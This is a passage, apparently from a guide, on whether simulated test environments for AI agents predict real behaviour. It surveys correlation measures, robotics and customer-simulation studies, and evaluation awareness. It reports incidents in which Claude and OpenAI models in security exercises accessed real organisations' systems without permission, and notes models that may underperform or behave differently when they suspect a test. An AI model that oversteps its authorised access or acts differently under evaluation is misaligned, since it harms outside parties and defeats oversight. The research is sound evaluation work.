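A consistent gap can be corrected. The straight line that best fits these figures is real score = 0.65 × simulated score − 3. Its predictions miss the real scores by about 5 points on average, compared with 24 for the uncorrected simulated scores. That makes the line look more accurate than it is, because it was fitted to the same five agents. The engineers should test it on a sixth agent before relying on it.

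Five agents are also too few to establish much. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.09 to 0.99. Eight of the 120 possible orderings of five agents give a rank correlation of at least 0.8, so a simulator that ordered the agents at random would do this well one time in fifteen.

Li, Hsu and colleagues proposed their measure because both correlations can mislead. Pearson's correlation falls when the relationship between simulated and real scores is curved, even if the simulator gets the order right. It can also change drastically when the agents have similar real scores, because small random differences then determine the result. Rank correlation is unaffected by this curvature, but it counts every swap of neighbours equally, whether the agents' real scores differ by one point or forty. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation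 for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore reports all three measures. None of them would reveal the 24-point gap in the example, so an evaluator should report that as well.

### A robot that slid along walls

The method comes from robotics. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argued for judging a simulator mainly by whether comparisons made in it hold in reality, and only secondarily by how realistic it looks. They tested this with a small wheeled robot that had to reach a given point in a room without getting stuck.

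Nine navigation models drove the same routes in a real room and in three-dimensional scans of it. The room measured 6.5 by 10 metres, and cardboard obstacles were arranged in three layouts, each scanned separately. Each model made 45 runs in the real room and 45 in the scans, for a total of 810 runs across all models. The real runs took 40.5 hours, while the simulated runs took less than a minute.

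The researchers began with nearly the same simulator settings as a 2019 competition held entirely in simulation. Almost every model reached its goal nearly every time in the simulator, but success rates on the robot varied widely, and the correlation between the two success rates was only 0.18. A second score, which also rewards short routes, had a correlation of 0.603. Even so, the simulator ranked nine of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

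One major cause was how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall at an angle slid along it, and the models had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped when it touched something, so the same behaviour left it stuck. A rater who compared the scan with the room would have found a close match in shape and appearance, but could easily have missed the fault because it only appeared when a robot hit something.

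Kadian and colleagues then tried the simulator with sliding on and off, and with different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting had no sliding and no random error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and to 0.875 for the score that includes route length, with five pairs in the wrong order instead of nine. The average gap in the second measure, calculated from the individual scores in the paper, fell from about 14 points to about 5.

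Real robots never move exactly as commanded, so a rater working from a list of conditions would score a simulator with random movement error above one without it. Yet the simulator without it gave better predictions. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error didn't match the real robot's. A rater therefore shouldn't assume that a poor copy of a condition is better than none.

The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best for these nine models in this room and then reported results for the same models and room. Still, the fault with sliding has a clear physical explanation, so the improvement is unlikely to be all luck. A stronger test would apply the chosen settings to new models in another building.

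### Ranking robot arms with SIMPLER

Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks for testing robot arms, as a cheap way to tell which policies were improving. A policy is the program that chooses a robot's actions, and the ones in this study had learned from recordings of real robots. The researchers wanted any policy that beat another on the real robot to also beat it in simulation, but they did not aim to reproduce real success rates exactly.

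They compared policies over about 1,500 runs on copies of two common robot setups. For six policies on one of the robots, they tried two ways to handle differences in appearance. The first varied the simulated scene's appearance at random and averaged the results. The second matched it to the real scene by pasting a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and adjusting the surfaces of the objects and the arm. As a baseline, they ranked the policies by how closely their actions matched recorded demonstrations, a common shortcut that needs no simulator. These are the averages over three groups of tasks: picking up a drinks can, moving one object near another, and opening and closing drawers.

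| Way to compare the policies | Mean maximum rank violation | Correlation with real success |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded demonstrations | 37.5 points | 0.31 |
| Simulation with varied appearance | 14.3 points | 0.78 |
| Simulation matched to the real scene | 5.6 points | 0.92 |

High correlations are easier to reach with this set of policies because three of the six are the same policy at different stages of training, including the beginning. Almost any working simulator will rank the earliest version near the bottom. Developers usually have to choose between two good policies, which is harder.

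The researchers also tested what happens when only some parts of a scene match. With three policies on the drawer tasks, the average gap was 27.2 points with no matching and 13.6 points with full matching. But when they matched the background and the drawer but not the robot arm, the rank violation rose from 8.7 to 14.2 points. They suspect the inconsistent appearance confused the policies. McMahan and colleagues found something similar with people, who performed worse when only the display or only the controls improved.

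Even with everything matched, the simulated success rates were off by more than 13 percentage points on average. SIMPLER shows the same pattern as the five refund agents, but with a smaller gap.

The most convincing evidence came from a prediction the researchers made before they had real data to check it. In simulation, one policy, Octo-Base, was very sensitive to the arm's appearance. It never succeeded with the original surface but succeeded in 29.3% of runs with one of the adjusted ones. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. To test whether this difference held in reality, the researchers wrapped the real arm in several kinds of gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance dropped more than RT-1-X's. Nobody had tuned the simulator to produce this result, so it is better evidence than a high correlation on the policies used to build the simulator.

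### Newer correlations and how pooling inflates them

Simulators of the same kind can differ greatly in how well they predict real results. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared systems that process a robot's camera images. Their scores on existing simulated tasks had a correlation of −0.475 with their results on real robots, so the systems that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. When the researchers built simulations that mirrored the real experiments, the correlation was 0.895.

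*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real results on tasks where a robot picks something up. The real results came from 752 runs in RoboArena, an existing evaluation on physical robots. These runs make each policy's real score more precise, but the correlation still has only one data point per policy. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because fewer real runs were available.

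Researchers continue to use these measures. *SimFoundry* (2026), on automatically generated scenes, reports the correlation and the rank violation. *H2RBench* (2026), on robots that learn from human demonstrations, adds the rank correlation and calculates both correlations over 16 combinations of method and task.

Pooling tasks in this way gives more data points, but the correlation can then be high only because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose two agents try an easy task and a hard one. On the easy task, agent A scores 90% in simulation and 80% in reality, while B scores 80% and 90%. On the hard task, A scores 20% and 10%, and B scores 10% and 20%. The correlation over the four pairs is 0.96, yet the simulator ranks the agents in the wrong order on both tasks. *H2RBench* guards against this by calculating the rank violation within each task, which would be 10 percentage points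 in this example.

### Whether faithful environments reveal more unsafe behaviour

Li, Fung and colleagues surveyed safety benchmarks and concluded that, for agents that work through text and tools, benchmarks higher on the ladder of environment types consistently record more unsafe behaviour than lower ones that test similar risks. If so, a simple test environment would make agents look safer than they are.

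The main example compares OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers, with ToolEmu, in which a language model writes the tools' replies. In OpenAgentSafety, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks classed as safety-vulnerable. In ToolEmu, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time.

These are not paired runs, and the difference could have other causes. The tasks are different. ToolEmu's figure is for its safest agent, so the other agents must have done worse. The percentages also have different denominators. For example, if only half of a benchmark's tasks were safety-vulnerable, unsafe behaviour in 50% of those would be 25% of all tasks, about the same as ToolEmu's figure.

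The survey also includes a counterexample. Agent-SafetyBench runs its 2,000 test cases in simulated environments, so it sits below OpenAgentSafety on the ladder. The 16 agents tested behaved safely in 30.4% of cases on average, and their unsafe rate of about 70% is in the middle of OpenAgentSafety's range.

An experiment in the same paper supports the claim better, because it at least compares the same models on the same general risk. Li, Fung and colleagues ran twelve models on two benchmarks that hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. In InjecAgent, which they place on the lower of the two rungs, the attacks never succeeded against ten models and succeeded in 2% and 42% of cases against the other two. In AgentDojo, which they place higher, the attacks succeeded in 40% to 100% of cases, and every model did worse than in InjecAgent.

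But the tasks and the wording of the attacks still differ, and AgentDojo's place on the ladder is debatable. Every AgentDojo attack also succeeded against three leading models, a result extreme enough that the scoring should be checked. The researchers defend the result as consistent across AgentDojo's workspaces, but a scoring error would also produce consistent results.

A fair test would require building the same tasks with emulated tools and with real ones, then running the same agents on both versions. This would be slow, as Li, Fung and colleagues put the time at about 15 minutes with emulation and 8 hours with a real sandbox. Agents could look either safer or more dangerous with the real tools. A realistic environment gives an agent more ways to do damage, but it is usually harder to work in, and an agent that can't operate the software may fail to complete a harmful action it has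 started. WASP, the benchmark that uses live websites, calls this "security by incompetence". Until someone runs the comparison, a rater has no good reason to assume that a low-fidelity test makes every agent look safer.

ToolEmu's errors further complicate the comparison. Li, Fung and colleagues give it a false positive rate of 31.2%, but that is the share of its reported failures that reviewers rejected. The share of safe runs that it wrongly reports as failures may be much lower. In 100 runs of the safest agent, ToolEmu would report about 24 failures. If reviewers rejected 31.2% of those, 7 or 8 would be false and about 16 real. If ToolEmu missed no failures, the number of safe runs would be 84, and it would have wrongly reported about 9% of them as failures.

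Correcting for this would lower the safest agent's failure rate from 23.9% to about 16%, widening the difference from OpenAgentSafety. Counting missed failures would raise the rate again, but reviewing only the reported failures doesn't show how many were missed.

### Real people in place of simulated customers

*τ-bench*, the customer service test with simulated customers, has allowed more careful comparisons because researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep everything else the same. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that such direct comparisons were scarce, although many studies relied on simulated users. Two comparisons from 2026 report how the agent's success changes when a person replaces the simulated customer.

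Seshadri and colleagues chose their 18 tasks so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%. The simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. These errors partly cancelled out in the average, so the difference of about 5 points makes the match look closer than it was.

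To prevent this, the researchers used a calibration error. They grouped the tasks by difficulty, took the absolute difference between the two success rates in each group, and averaged these differences with weights:

Calibration error = Σ w_b |p_b(simulated) − p_b(human)|

Here p_b is the success rate in group b, and w_b is that group's share of the conversations with people. The result was 15.1 points, about three times the difference between the averages. Part of that gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers used only five simulated runs per task to sort the tasks.

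The error also depended on who the customers were. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 15.6 points in Kenya, 17.6 in Nigeria and 18.9 in India. A shop that checks its simulated customers against one group of people shouldn't assume the result holds for other groups.

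*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports a broader comparison between 451 people, recruited to cover all 165 tasks, and 31 language models playing the customer. Three separate groups of people did every task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another. That difference is a useful baseline, because a simulator can't be expected to match one group of people better than another group does. The calibration error was 8.1 points between groups of people and 9.6 points for GPT-4o, the best simulator in the paper's main table.

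The study also graded how closely each simulator's behaviour resembled people's, for features such as politeness, how much information a message contains, and reactions to the agent's mistakes. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, the score is:

Similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, if simulated customers were polite in 60% of their messages and real people in 20%, the score would be 100 × 40/80 = 50. The researchers averaged these scores into four behaviour grades, then combined the grades with the calibration error and with how well the simulator's ratings of the agent matched people's. On the resulting scale of 0 to 100, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

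The study's main table gives both descriptive grades and outcomes for 16 simulators, so it can be used to check the grades against outcomes. Each simulator's average across the four behaviour grades has a correlation of about −0.65 with its calibration error, so simulators that behaved more like people tended to predict the agent's success better. But much of this correlation comes from two poor simulators, and without them it is only about −0.25.

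Individual cases show why the relationship is weak. GPT-5.1 had the second-highest average for behaviour but the third-largest calibration error, at 17.2 points. GPT-4o had the smallest error, although its communication style scored 31.5, compared with 87.4 when people were scored against one another. HumanLike-7B, a model trained to write like a person, had the largest error, at 22 points. On this evidence, a behaviour grade can be used to rule out a very bad simulated customer but is a poor guide for choosing among reasonable ones.

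Both studies kept the same agent throughout, so they can measure how far off a simulated success rate is. Unlike the robotics studies, they can't show whether simulation ranks different agents correctly, which a shop choosing between two refund agents needs to know. The participants also dealt with τ-bench's invented orders and simulated tools, so the studies replaced the simulated customers with people but kept the shop simulated.

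The scores in both arms also came from τ-bench's own check of the database. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* found that this check was only weakly related to how people rated the service. Ratings from a language model weren't a good substitute either. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. If the deployment claim is about customer satisfaction, the paired runs have to include ratings from customers.

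### Copied and live websites

For agents that shop or book travel through a browser, the engineers need to copy the website, give several agents the same tasks on the copy and on the original, and calculate the same measures as for the five refund agents.

Prices and layouts on a live site change, and some visitors see a different version of a page from others. If the engineers test agents on the copy in March and on the live site in May, part of the difference they measure will come from two months of changes to the site. It is better to copy the site and alternate runs between the copy and the live site on the same day. The engineers should also run each agent twice on the live site, because the difference between those two runs limits how closely any copy can match, just as the second group of people did for simulated customers.

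Scoring is a less obvious problem. On the copy, a program can check the database for exactly what the agent ordered, but on someone else's live site, the engineers can only see the pages. If they score the copy from its database and the live site from its pages, an apparent gap between the two may come from the scoring. They should score both from the pages and use the copy's database to find out how often that method is wrong.

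Tasks on the live site also have to stop before any irreversible step, for instance after the agent fills the basket but before it pays. The comparison then provides no evidence about payment. If the live site blocks automated visitors, the engineers should record the blocked runs separately instead of excluding them, because the deployed agent may be blocked too.

### When real runs are unsafe or impossible

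Evaluators can't let an agent attack a real company to check whether a simulated network gave the right result. Singh and colleagues describe a similar problem with a robot arm that passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object. The simulation might have idealised how the gripper deforms under pressure, or assumed perfectly regular timing when the real controller has small delays. Engineers can measure both the deformation and the delays without repeating the dangerous task.

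In a partial comparison, the engineers check only the parts of the simulation that can be checked safely. One of Singh and colleagues' examples is a warehouse robot on a test stand. The real control software drives a real gripper that holds a contained load, while the rest of the warehouse is simulated. A safety relay stops the robot if the contact force exceeds a set limit. The stand provides evidence about the real devices and their timing, but not about what happens when a person steps into the robot's path. For the refund agent, the engineers could connect the real payment service to accounts belonging to the shop's staff. They would then see the service's real delays and refusals, but not how customers respond to them.

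Engineers can also replay logs from the real system. Li, Hsu and colleagues sent recorded commands from a real robot to the simulated arm and measured how far its path strayed from the recorded one. They then compared three versions of the arm's controls on the task of picking up a can. The versions with path errors of 0.131, 0.267 and 0.432 on their scale had rank violations of 3.1, 7.0 and 10.0 points, respectively. Three versions on one task are limited evidence, but they suggest that a simple replay can indicate how well a simulator will rank policies.

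The same approach could partly make up for the lack of defenders in "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. A security team could run the traffic an agent produced there through a real company's detection software to see which step would have set off an alarm. But the recording is fixed, so the team would not learn whether the agent would have responded to the alarm by giving up or by trying something harder to detect.

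Engineers can give a refund agent the first part of an old conversation and compare its next decision with the clerk's, provided the clerk was right. Once the agent replies differently, the customer's recorded answer may no longer make sense. If this happens in one turn out of ten, fewer than half of the conversations are still usable after seven turns (0.9⁷ ≈ 48%). Replay is therefore better for checking single decisions than for predicting how whole conversations will end.

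If some real use is acceptable, a limited pilot gives more direct evidence. The engineers write down the test shop's prediction, let the agent handle a small number of live conversations, and compare the results with the prediction. Suppose the prediction is that the agent will resolve 80% of requests, but the agent resolves 56 of the first 100. The 95% confidence interval for its resolution rate is about 46% to 65%, so even this small pilot shows that the prediction was clearly too high.

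Detecting rare failures takes a larger pilot and a limit on the damage. For example, the shop could run 500 conversations and cap each refund at 50 euros. If the agent makes a forbidden refund in one conversation out of 100, the shop can expect about five, costing at most 250 euros in total, and has an over 99% chance of seeing at least one. The same pilot can't confirm the manager's claim that forbidden refunds occur in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. That would again take about 3,000 conversations without a forbidden refund.

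The limits on a pilot also change what it tests. If a clerk approves every refund, the pilot measures the agent and the clerk together, so the shop should record what the agent proposed before the clerk corrected it. Customers may push harder for a refund of 500 euros than for one of 50, so a pilot limited to small refunds may not test the agent under that pressure. The engineers should choose conversations at random from those within the limit, because staff who choose by hand are likely to handle the angry customers themselves.

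## When the agent can tell a test from real use

A rater's list of deployment conditions usually leaves out details that don't affect the task. If the shop's engineers had replaced every customer's name with "Test Customer", the refund policy would still apply to every order in the same way, and the rater could fairly mark the records as reproduced. But an agent that read the name might conclude that it was in a test.

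Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for an agent's recognition that it is being tested, whether the agent states it or they infer it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes how this awareness can distort results in both directions. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it detects that its actions have no consequences. In a test of ability, it may deliberately underperform or exploit what it knows about the task.

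### How small signs add up

The test shop might contain many other signs. Its customers may have no purchases before this week, or all their orders may date from the same minute. The first file the agent opens may contain an administrator's password that nobody would leave there. Each of these occasionally happens in a real shop too, so what matters is how much more often it happens in tests:

Odds of a test after the sign = odds before × (frequency in tests / frequency in deployment)

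Suppose tests and real use start out equally likely, and the agent meets ten signs that are each twice as common in tests. If the signs are independent, the odds that it is in a test become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Real signs are rarely independent, since an engineer who invents the customers' names probably invents their purchase histories as well, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a rater who considers the signs one at a time could dismiss all ten as trivial. The calculation shows how much evidence the simulated shop contains, but agents may differ in how much of it they use.

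### From the perceptual Turing test to the Web Turing Score

In 1992, Steuer suggested that media might one day pass a test of this kind, a "perceptual Turing test", meaning that people could not distinguish what a medium presents from its real counterpart. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation. Steuer had left resemblance out of his definition of vividness, but this test depends on it, because the judge needs something real to compare with. In a test of a refund agent's environment, the agent itself would be the judge, and it would judge from text.

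In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to websites. They trained language models on more than a million recorded interactions to predict the page that a browser shows after an action. To calculate their Web Turing Score, they give a judge model the predicted page and the real one, unlabeled, and it picks the more realistic one. The score is the percentage of pairs in which it picks the prediction, so 50 means the judge does no better than chance.

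Their smallest model scored 42.2 with GPT-4o as the judge but only 31.7 with Claude Opus 4.1. The ranking of the seven simulators hardly changed, but the result shows that whether a simulator is indistinguishable from the real thing depends on the judge. The shop's engineers should therefore use the language model behind their own agent as the judge.

A high score also doesn't mean that a simulation is correct. In one part of the test, models described in plain language how a page would change. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.1's descriptions to the real ones in 63% of pairs, although Opus's descriptions scored only 29.4 out of 100 for factual accuracy. Nor is a score well above 50 better than a score of 50, because a judge that consistently prefers the simulation can tell the two apart, even though it is wrong about which is real. An agent with better knowledge of live websites could use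 the same differences to recognise the test.

The score rates one page at a time, so it can miss patterns that an agent sees over a whole session. Xiao and colleagues report that their simulator tends to produce overly optimistic results that suit the agent's action. Each page may look plausible, but an agent might notice after thirty steps that everything it tries succeeds.

### Asking a model to sort transcripts

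Judging whole transcripts avoids that limitation. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and had twelve models judge which source each came from. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Simple accuracy would be harder to interpret, because a model that called every transcript a test would be right 55% of the time. The twelve models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

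These figures may partly reflect something other than the environment. When six models judged real transcripts from all six, every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's as the most like real use. Which model produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in these scores. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with another model didn't remove the effect. The test transcripts also contained more short questions, and the real ones more coding sessions, so a model could tell some of them apart by subject. Engineers who try this with the refund agent should have the same agent produce both sets of transcripts, on the same kinds of request.

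The wording of the questions also affects the results. A fixed set of questions lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for each model, so a poor result may be due to poorly worded questions. The method also assumes that models answer honestly.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures the realism of simulated audits by comparing them with real conversations. In each audit, one language model invents a scenario and writes the tool outputs, while the model under test acts in it. A copy of the tested model then compares the audit with a real conversation and picks the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. It picked the audit in 10% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1% for GPT-5.5.

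To improve this, the researchers had the auditing model draft four versions of each move and revise each one twice, using criticism from a copy of the tested model. The copy then chose the version most like real use. The win rate rose to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for GPT-5.5. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the same model chose the versions and judged the result. The real conversations were 20 ordinary chatbot exchanges, so the model may have recognized the audits by their subject matter.

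The more realistic audits also departed further from their instructions, and the misconduct they invited became less blatant and more gradual. Signs of misconduct rose for three of the tested models and fell for GPT-5.5, but the scenarios had changed, so these results don't show how any of the models would have behaved in the original ones if it had found them convincing.

In a simpler change, the researchers kept the scenarios the same but ran the models inside the coding software that customers use, with its real instructions and tool descriptions. In coding audits, this raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%.

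When a model can sort test transcripts from real ones, it shows that the transcripts contain signs of a test and that the model can use them when asked. It doesn't show that an agent looks for those signs during a task, such as handling a refund. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat sorting accuracy as close to an upper bound on an agent's awareness that it is being tested.

### Counting statements of suspicion

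Researchers can get a lower bound on how often a model recognizes a test by reading the reasoning that many models write before they act and counting the runs that mention a test. The result depends on what counts as a mention. In *Trilemma* (2026), a judge model looks for any sign that the agent treats its workplace as constructed, including remarks about an unseen grader or fictional colleagues. A second judge then lists each such sentence and labels its subject. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) grades the strength of the suspicion, counts a score of 4 or more as awareness, and includes remarks about a "sandbox". Including those remarks would be misleading for a coding agent that customers also run in a sandbox, because they would correctly describe its normal surroundings.

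These counts can rise quickly during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% in Anthropic's own report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the system card). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) warns that developers use different measures, so the two rises aren't comparable. Either rise could mean that the model recognised more tests or that it mentioned them more often.

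Newer figures vary widely. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier audits in which some models voiced suspicion in 17% to 21% of cases. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found suspicion in 19% of hazardous tasks with a single exchange. The figure was 6% when the model kept acting and observing the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash accounted for most of the suspicion. The camera images weren't photorealistic, which a person would probably have noticed first, but the models rarely mentioned that their surroundings were simulated.

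A model may never mention being tested because its reasoning is hidden. In *SayDo*, the GPT models showed their reasoning too rarely for firm conclusions, and the researchers had only summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning. Models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, according to work that Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

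Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that a simple classifier trained on these activations separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but this doesn't show that the difference affects their behavior.

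### Changing one sign at a time

An experiment can test whether a sign affects behaviour. The engineers build two versions of the test shop that differ only in the customers' names, send the same requests to both, and compare how often the agent makes a forbidden refund. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about this many independent conversations:

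n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the rates are 10% and 15%, n is about 680. Finding no difference after 50 conversations would mean very little.

Even a large experiment can miss the effect of awareness. If an agent can already tell from empty purchase histories that it is being tested, making the customer names more plausible won't change its behavior. If its behavior does change, awareness may not be the cause. For example, an agent might refuse a refund to "Test Customer" because the name fails an identity check. Reading the agent's reasoning with both sets of names helps to distinguish these explanations.

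### When agents took real systems for part of a test

Agents can also mistake real systems for a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) is the first account of a serious case. Claude models were working on security exercises, built by Irregular, in which they had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company. Anthropic had told them in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

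Fortune (2026) reported that the models "broke out" of their test environment. Anthropic said its models used an open path, whereas OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier in a similar incident that month. In that incident, OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These are different failures for a containment rating, because in Anthropic's case the barrier was missing from the start.

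In July, Anthropic said that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September, it partly withdrew this claim in a longer analysis, which also added a fourth incident. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. The models' written reasoning shows four different views of their surroundings.

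| Model | How it described its surroundings | What it did about signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation, even after it had reached the real internet | Explained them away and continued |
| An internal research model | A complete replica of the internet | Tested them, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped much later when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company's system that belonged to the exercise | Accepted them and continued without checking whether it had permission |
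| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise, but never a simulation | Briefly considered that the systems might be unrelated, then continued |

Only two of the four described a simulated world. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but was wrong about what it had permission to do. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

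Anthropic then checked whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet. It showed each reply from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

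Anthropic got a more worrying result when it restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed itself to a harmful plan and added evidence that the systems were real. The model wrote that they might be real more often, with the share of reruns rising from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside its test environment just as often as before, in about 45% of reruns. It abandoned its original route only after an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

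Opus 4.7 responded to a different sign, a notice that access was not permitted, which cut its rate of action to about 23%. A direct instruction cut the rate to zero, while evidence that the company was real only lowered it from 69% to 67%. A rater's list should therefore include signs of who owns a system and who may use it, as well as signs that make the system look real.

These experiments restart recorded runs in the middle, so they may exaggerate how persistent the behaviour is. A sign's position also matters. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Engineers who add a sign and check only one reply may badly overestimate its effect on a long task.

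The Hugging Face incident shows why raters need to ask separately whether an agent thinks it is being tested and whether it thinks its actions are harmless. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reconstruction of the incident, notes that OpenAI's agents recognised a well-known public evaluation while it was happening. They were right that someone was testing them, but their actions still affected a real company. Counting statements such as "this is a test" helps answer only the first question.

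### Live connections and containment

The test shop's copied refund tool is less realistic than a live connection to the payment service, but it keeps the test contained. A live connection would remove one obvious sign of a test, but one wrong setting could then send out real money. Li, Jin and colleagues list safety, cost and privacy among the reasons for simulating such systems.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes three ways the engineers can limit the damage: restricting the agent's tools, isolating the computer it runs on, and controlling its access to outside networks. Some of these make the test less realistic than others. Isolating the computer changes little that a refund agent can observe, but cutting off the network removes the payment service. Making names and purchase histories more plausible doesn't weaken containment, so it makes sense to do that first.

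Telling a model that it has no internet access does not block access. In Anthropic's case, it made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. The engineers should state the scope truthfully and check every connection before the first run, because Mythos 5's response to the reminder shows how quickly an instruction can lose its effect.

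Greater realism also makes real use harder for an agent to recognize. As Anthropic points out, a realistic target is not clear evidence that an agent has left a security exercise, because these exercises commonly include realistic details. In the formula for the odds of a test, a realistic appearance becomes weaker evidence of real use the more often it occurs in tests, and it is no evidence once it is equally common in tests and real use. Steuer found the prospect of a perceptual Turing test exciting but also terrifying, because it would blur the distinction between representation and reality. An agent that relies on this distinction to avoid harm becomes less safe as simulations improve. A rule to use only the systems it has permission to use would work in both tests and real use.

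### Whether recognition matters if behaviour stays the same

Recognising a test does not distort the result if the agent behaves as it would have otherwise, and there is some evidence that agents do. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of awareness on outcomes. In one episode, a model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then poured the liquid as instructed. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* does not treat awareness as the main explanation for its agents' behaviour, although in one run a model went outside its task after concluding that it was in a test of ability.

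The argument is correct in principle, because a deployment claim is about what an agent does. But confirming that behaviour stays the same requires runs in which the agent doesn't recognise the test, and these are hard to get. Anthropic ran newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, and the two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, the runs can't show whether they would have held back on a real system.

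However, *SayDo* also contains evidence that some models act more safely when they suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it voiced suspicion and in 39% of the others, and two other models differed in the same direction. Suspicion may not be the cause, because an obviously dangerous request could make a model both more suspicious and more careful.

Suppose, though, that suspicion caused the whole 15-point difference and never arose in deployment. The test would then understate the agent's unsafe rate by 15 percentage points multiplied by the share of test runs in which the agent was suspicious. That is 3 points if it is suspicious in 20% of runs, and 12 points if it is suspicious in 80%. The error could therefore be tolerable for one version of an agent and serious for the next, even if the test shop stayed the same.

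## Combining grades into a verdict

After grading the tools, records and simulated customers, and looking for signs that reveal a test, a rater has separate findings, but the shop's manager has to make a single decision about whether to launch. Averaging the grades would give one score, but a test that supports the decision can get the same score as one that doesn't.

### What an average hides

Suppose the engineers have improved the test shop so that the refund tool now responds late or not at all in some conversations, and a few runs continue into a second simulated day. A rater gives six conditions illustrative grades from 0 (no evidence of a match) to 3 (well-documented evidence of a match).

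| Condition | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool behaviour | 3 | The engineers sent several hundred logged calls to the test tool and kept a field-by-field comparison with the live replies |
| Data | 2 | The orders come from the live records, but nobody has checked whether changing the names altered other fields |
| Timing | 2 | The delays follow the payment company's documentation, not measurements of the live service |
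| Customer behaviour | 1 | A language model follows a script and never keeps pressing after a refusal |
| Length of operation | 1 | The longest run covers two simulated days |
| Consequences | 0 | No money moves, and the test keeps no account of what a wrong refund would cost |

The average is 9/6, or 1.5. A second test shop with the opposite grades, from 0 for tool behaviour to 3 for consequences, would also average 1.5. The first shop is a reasonable place to test whether the agent applies the refund policy, but the second is useless for this because there is no evidence that its refund tool works like the live one.

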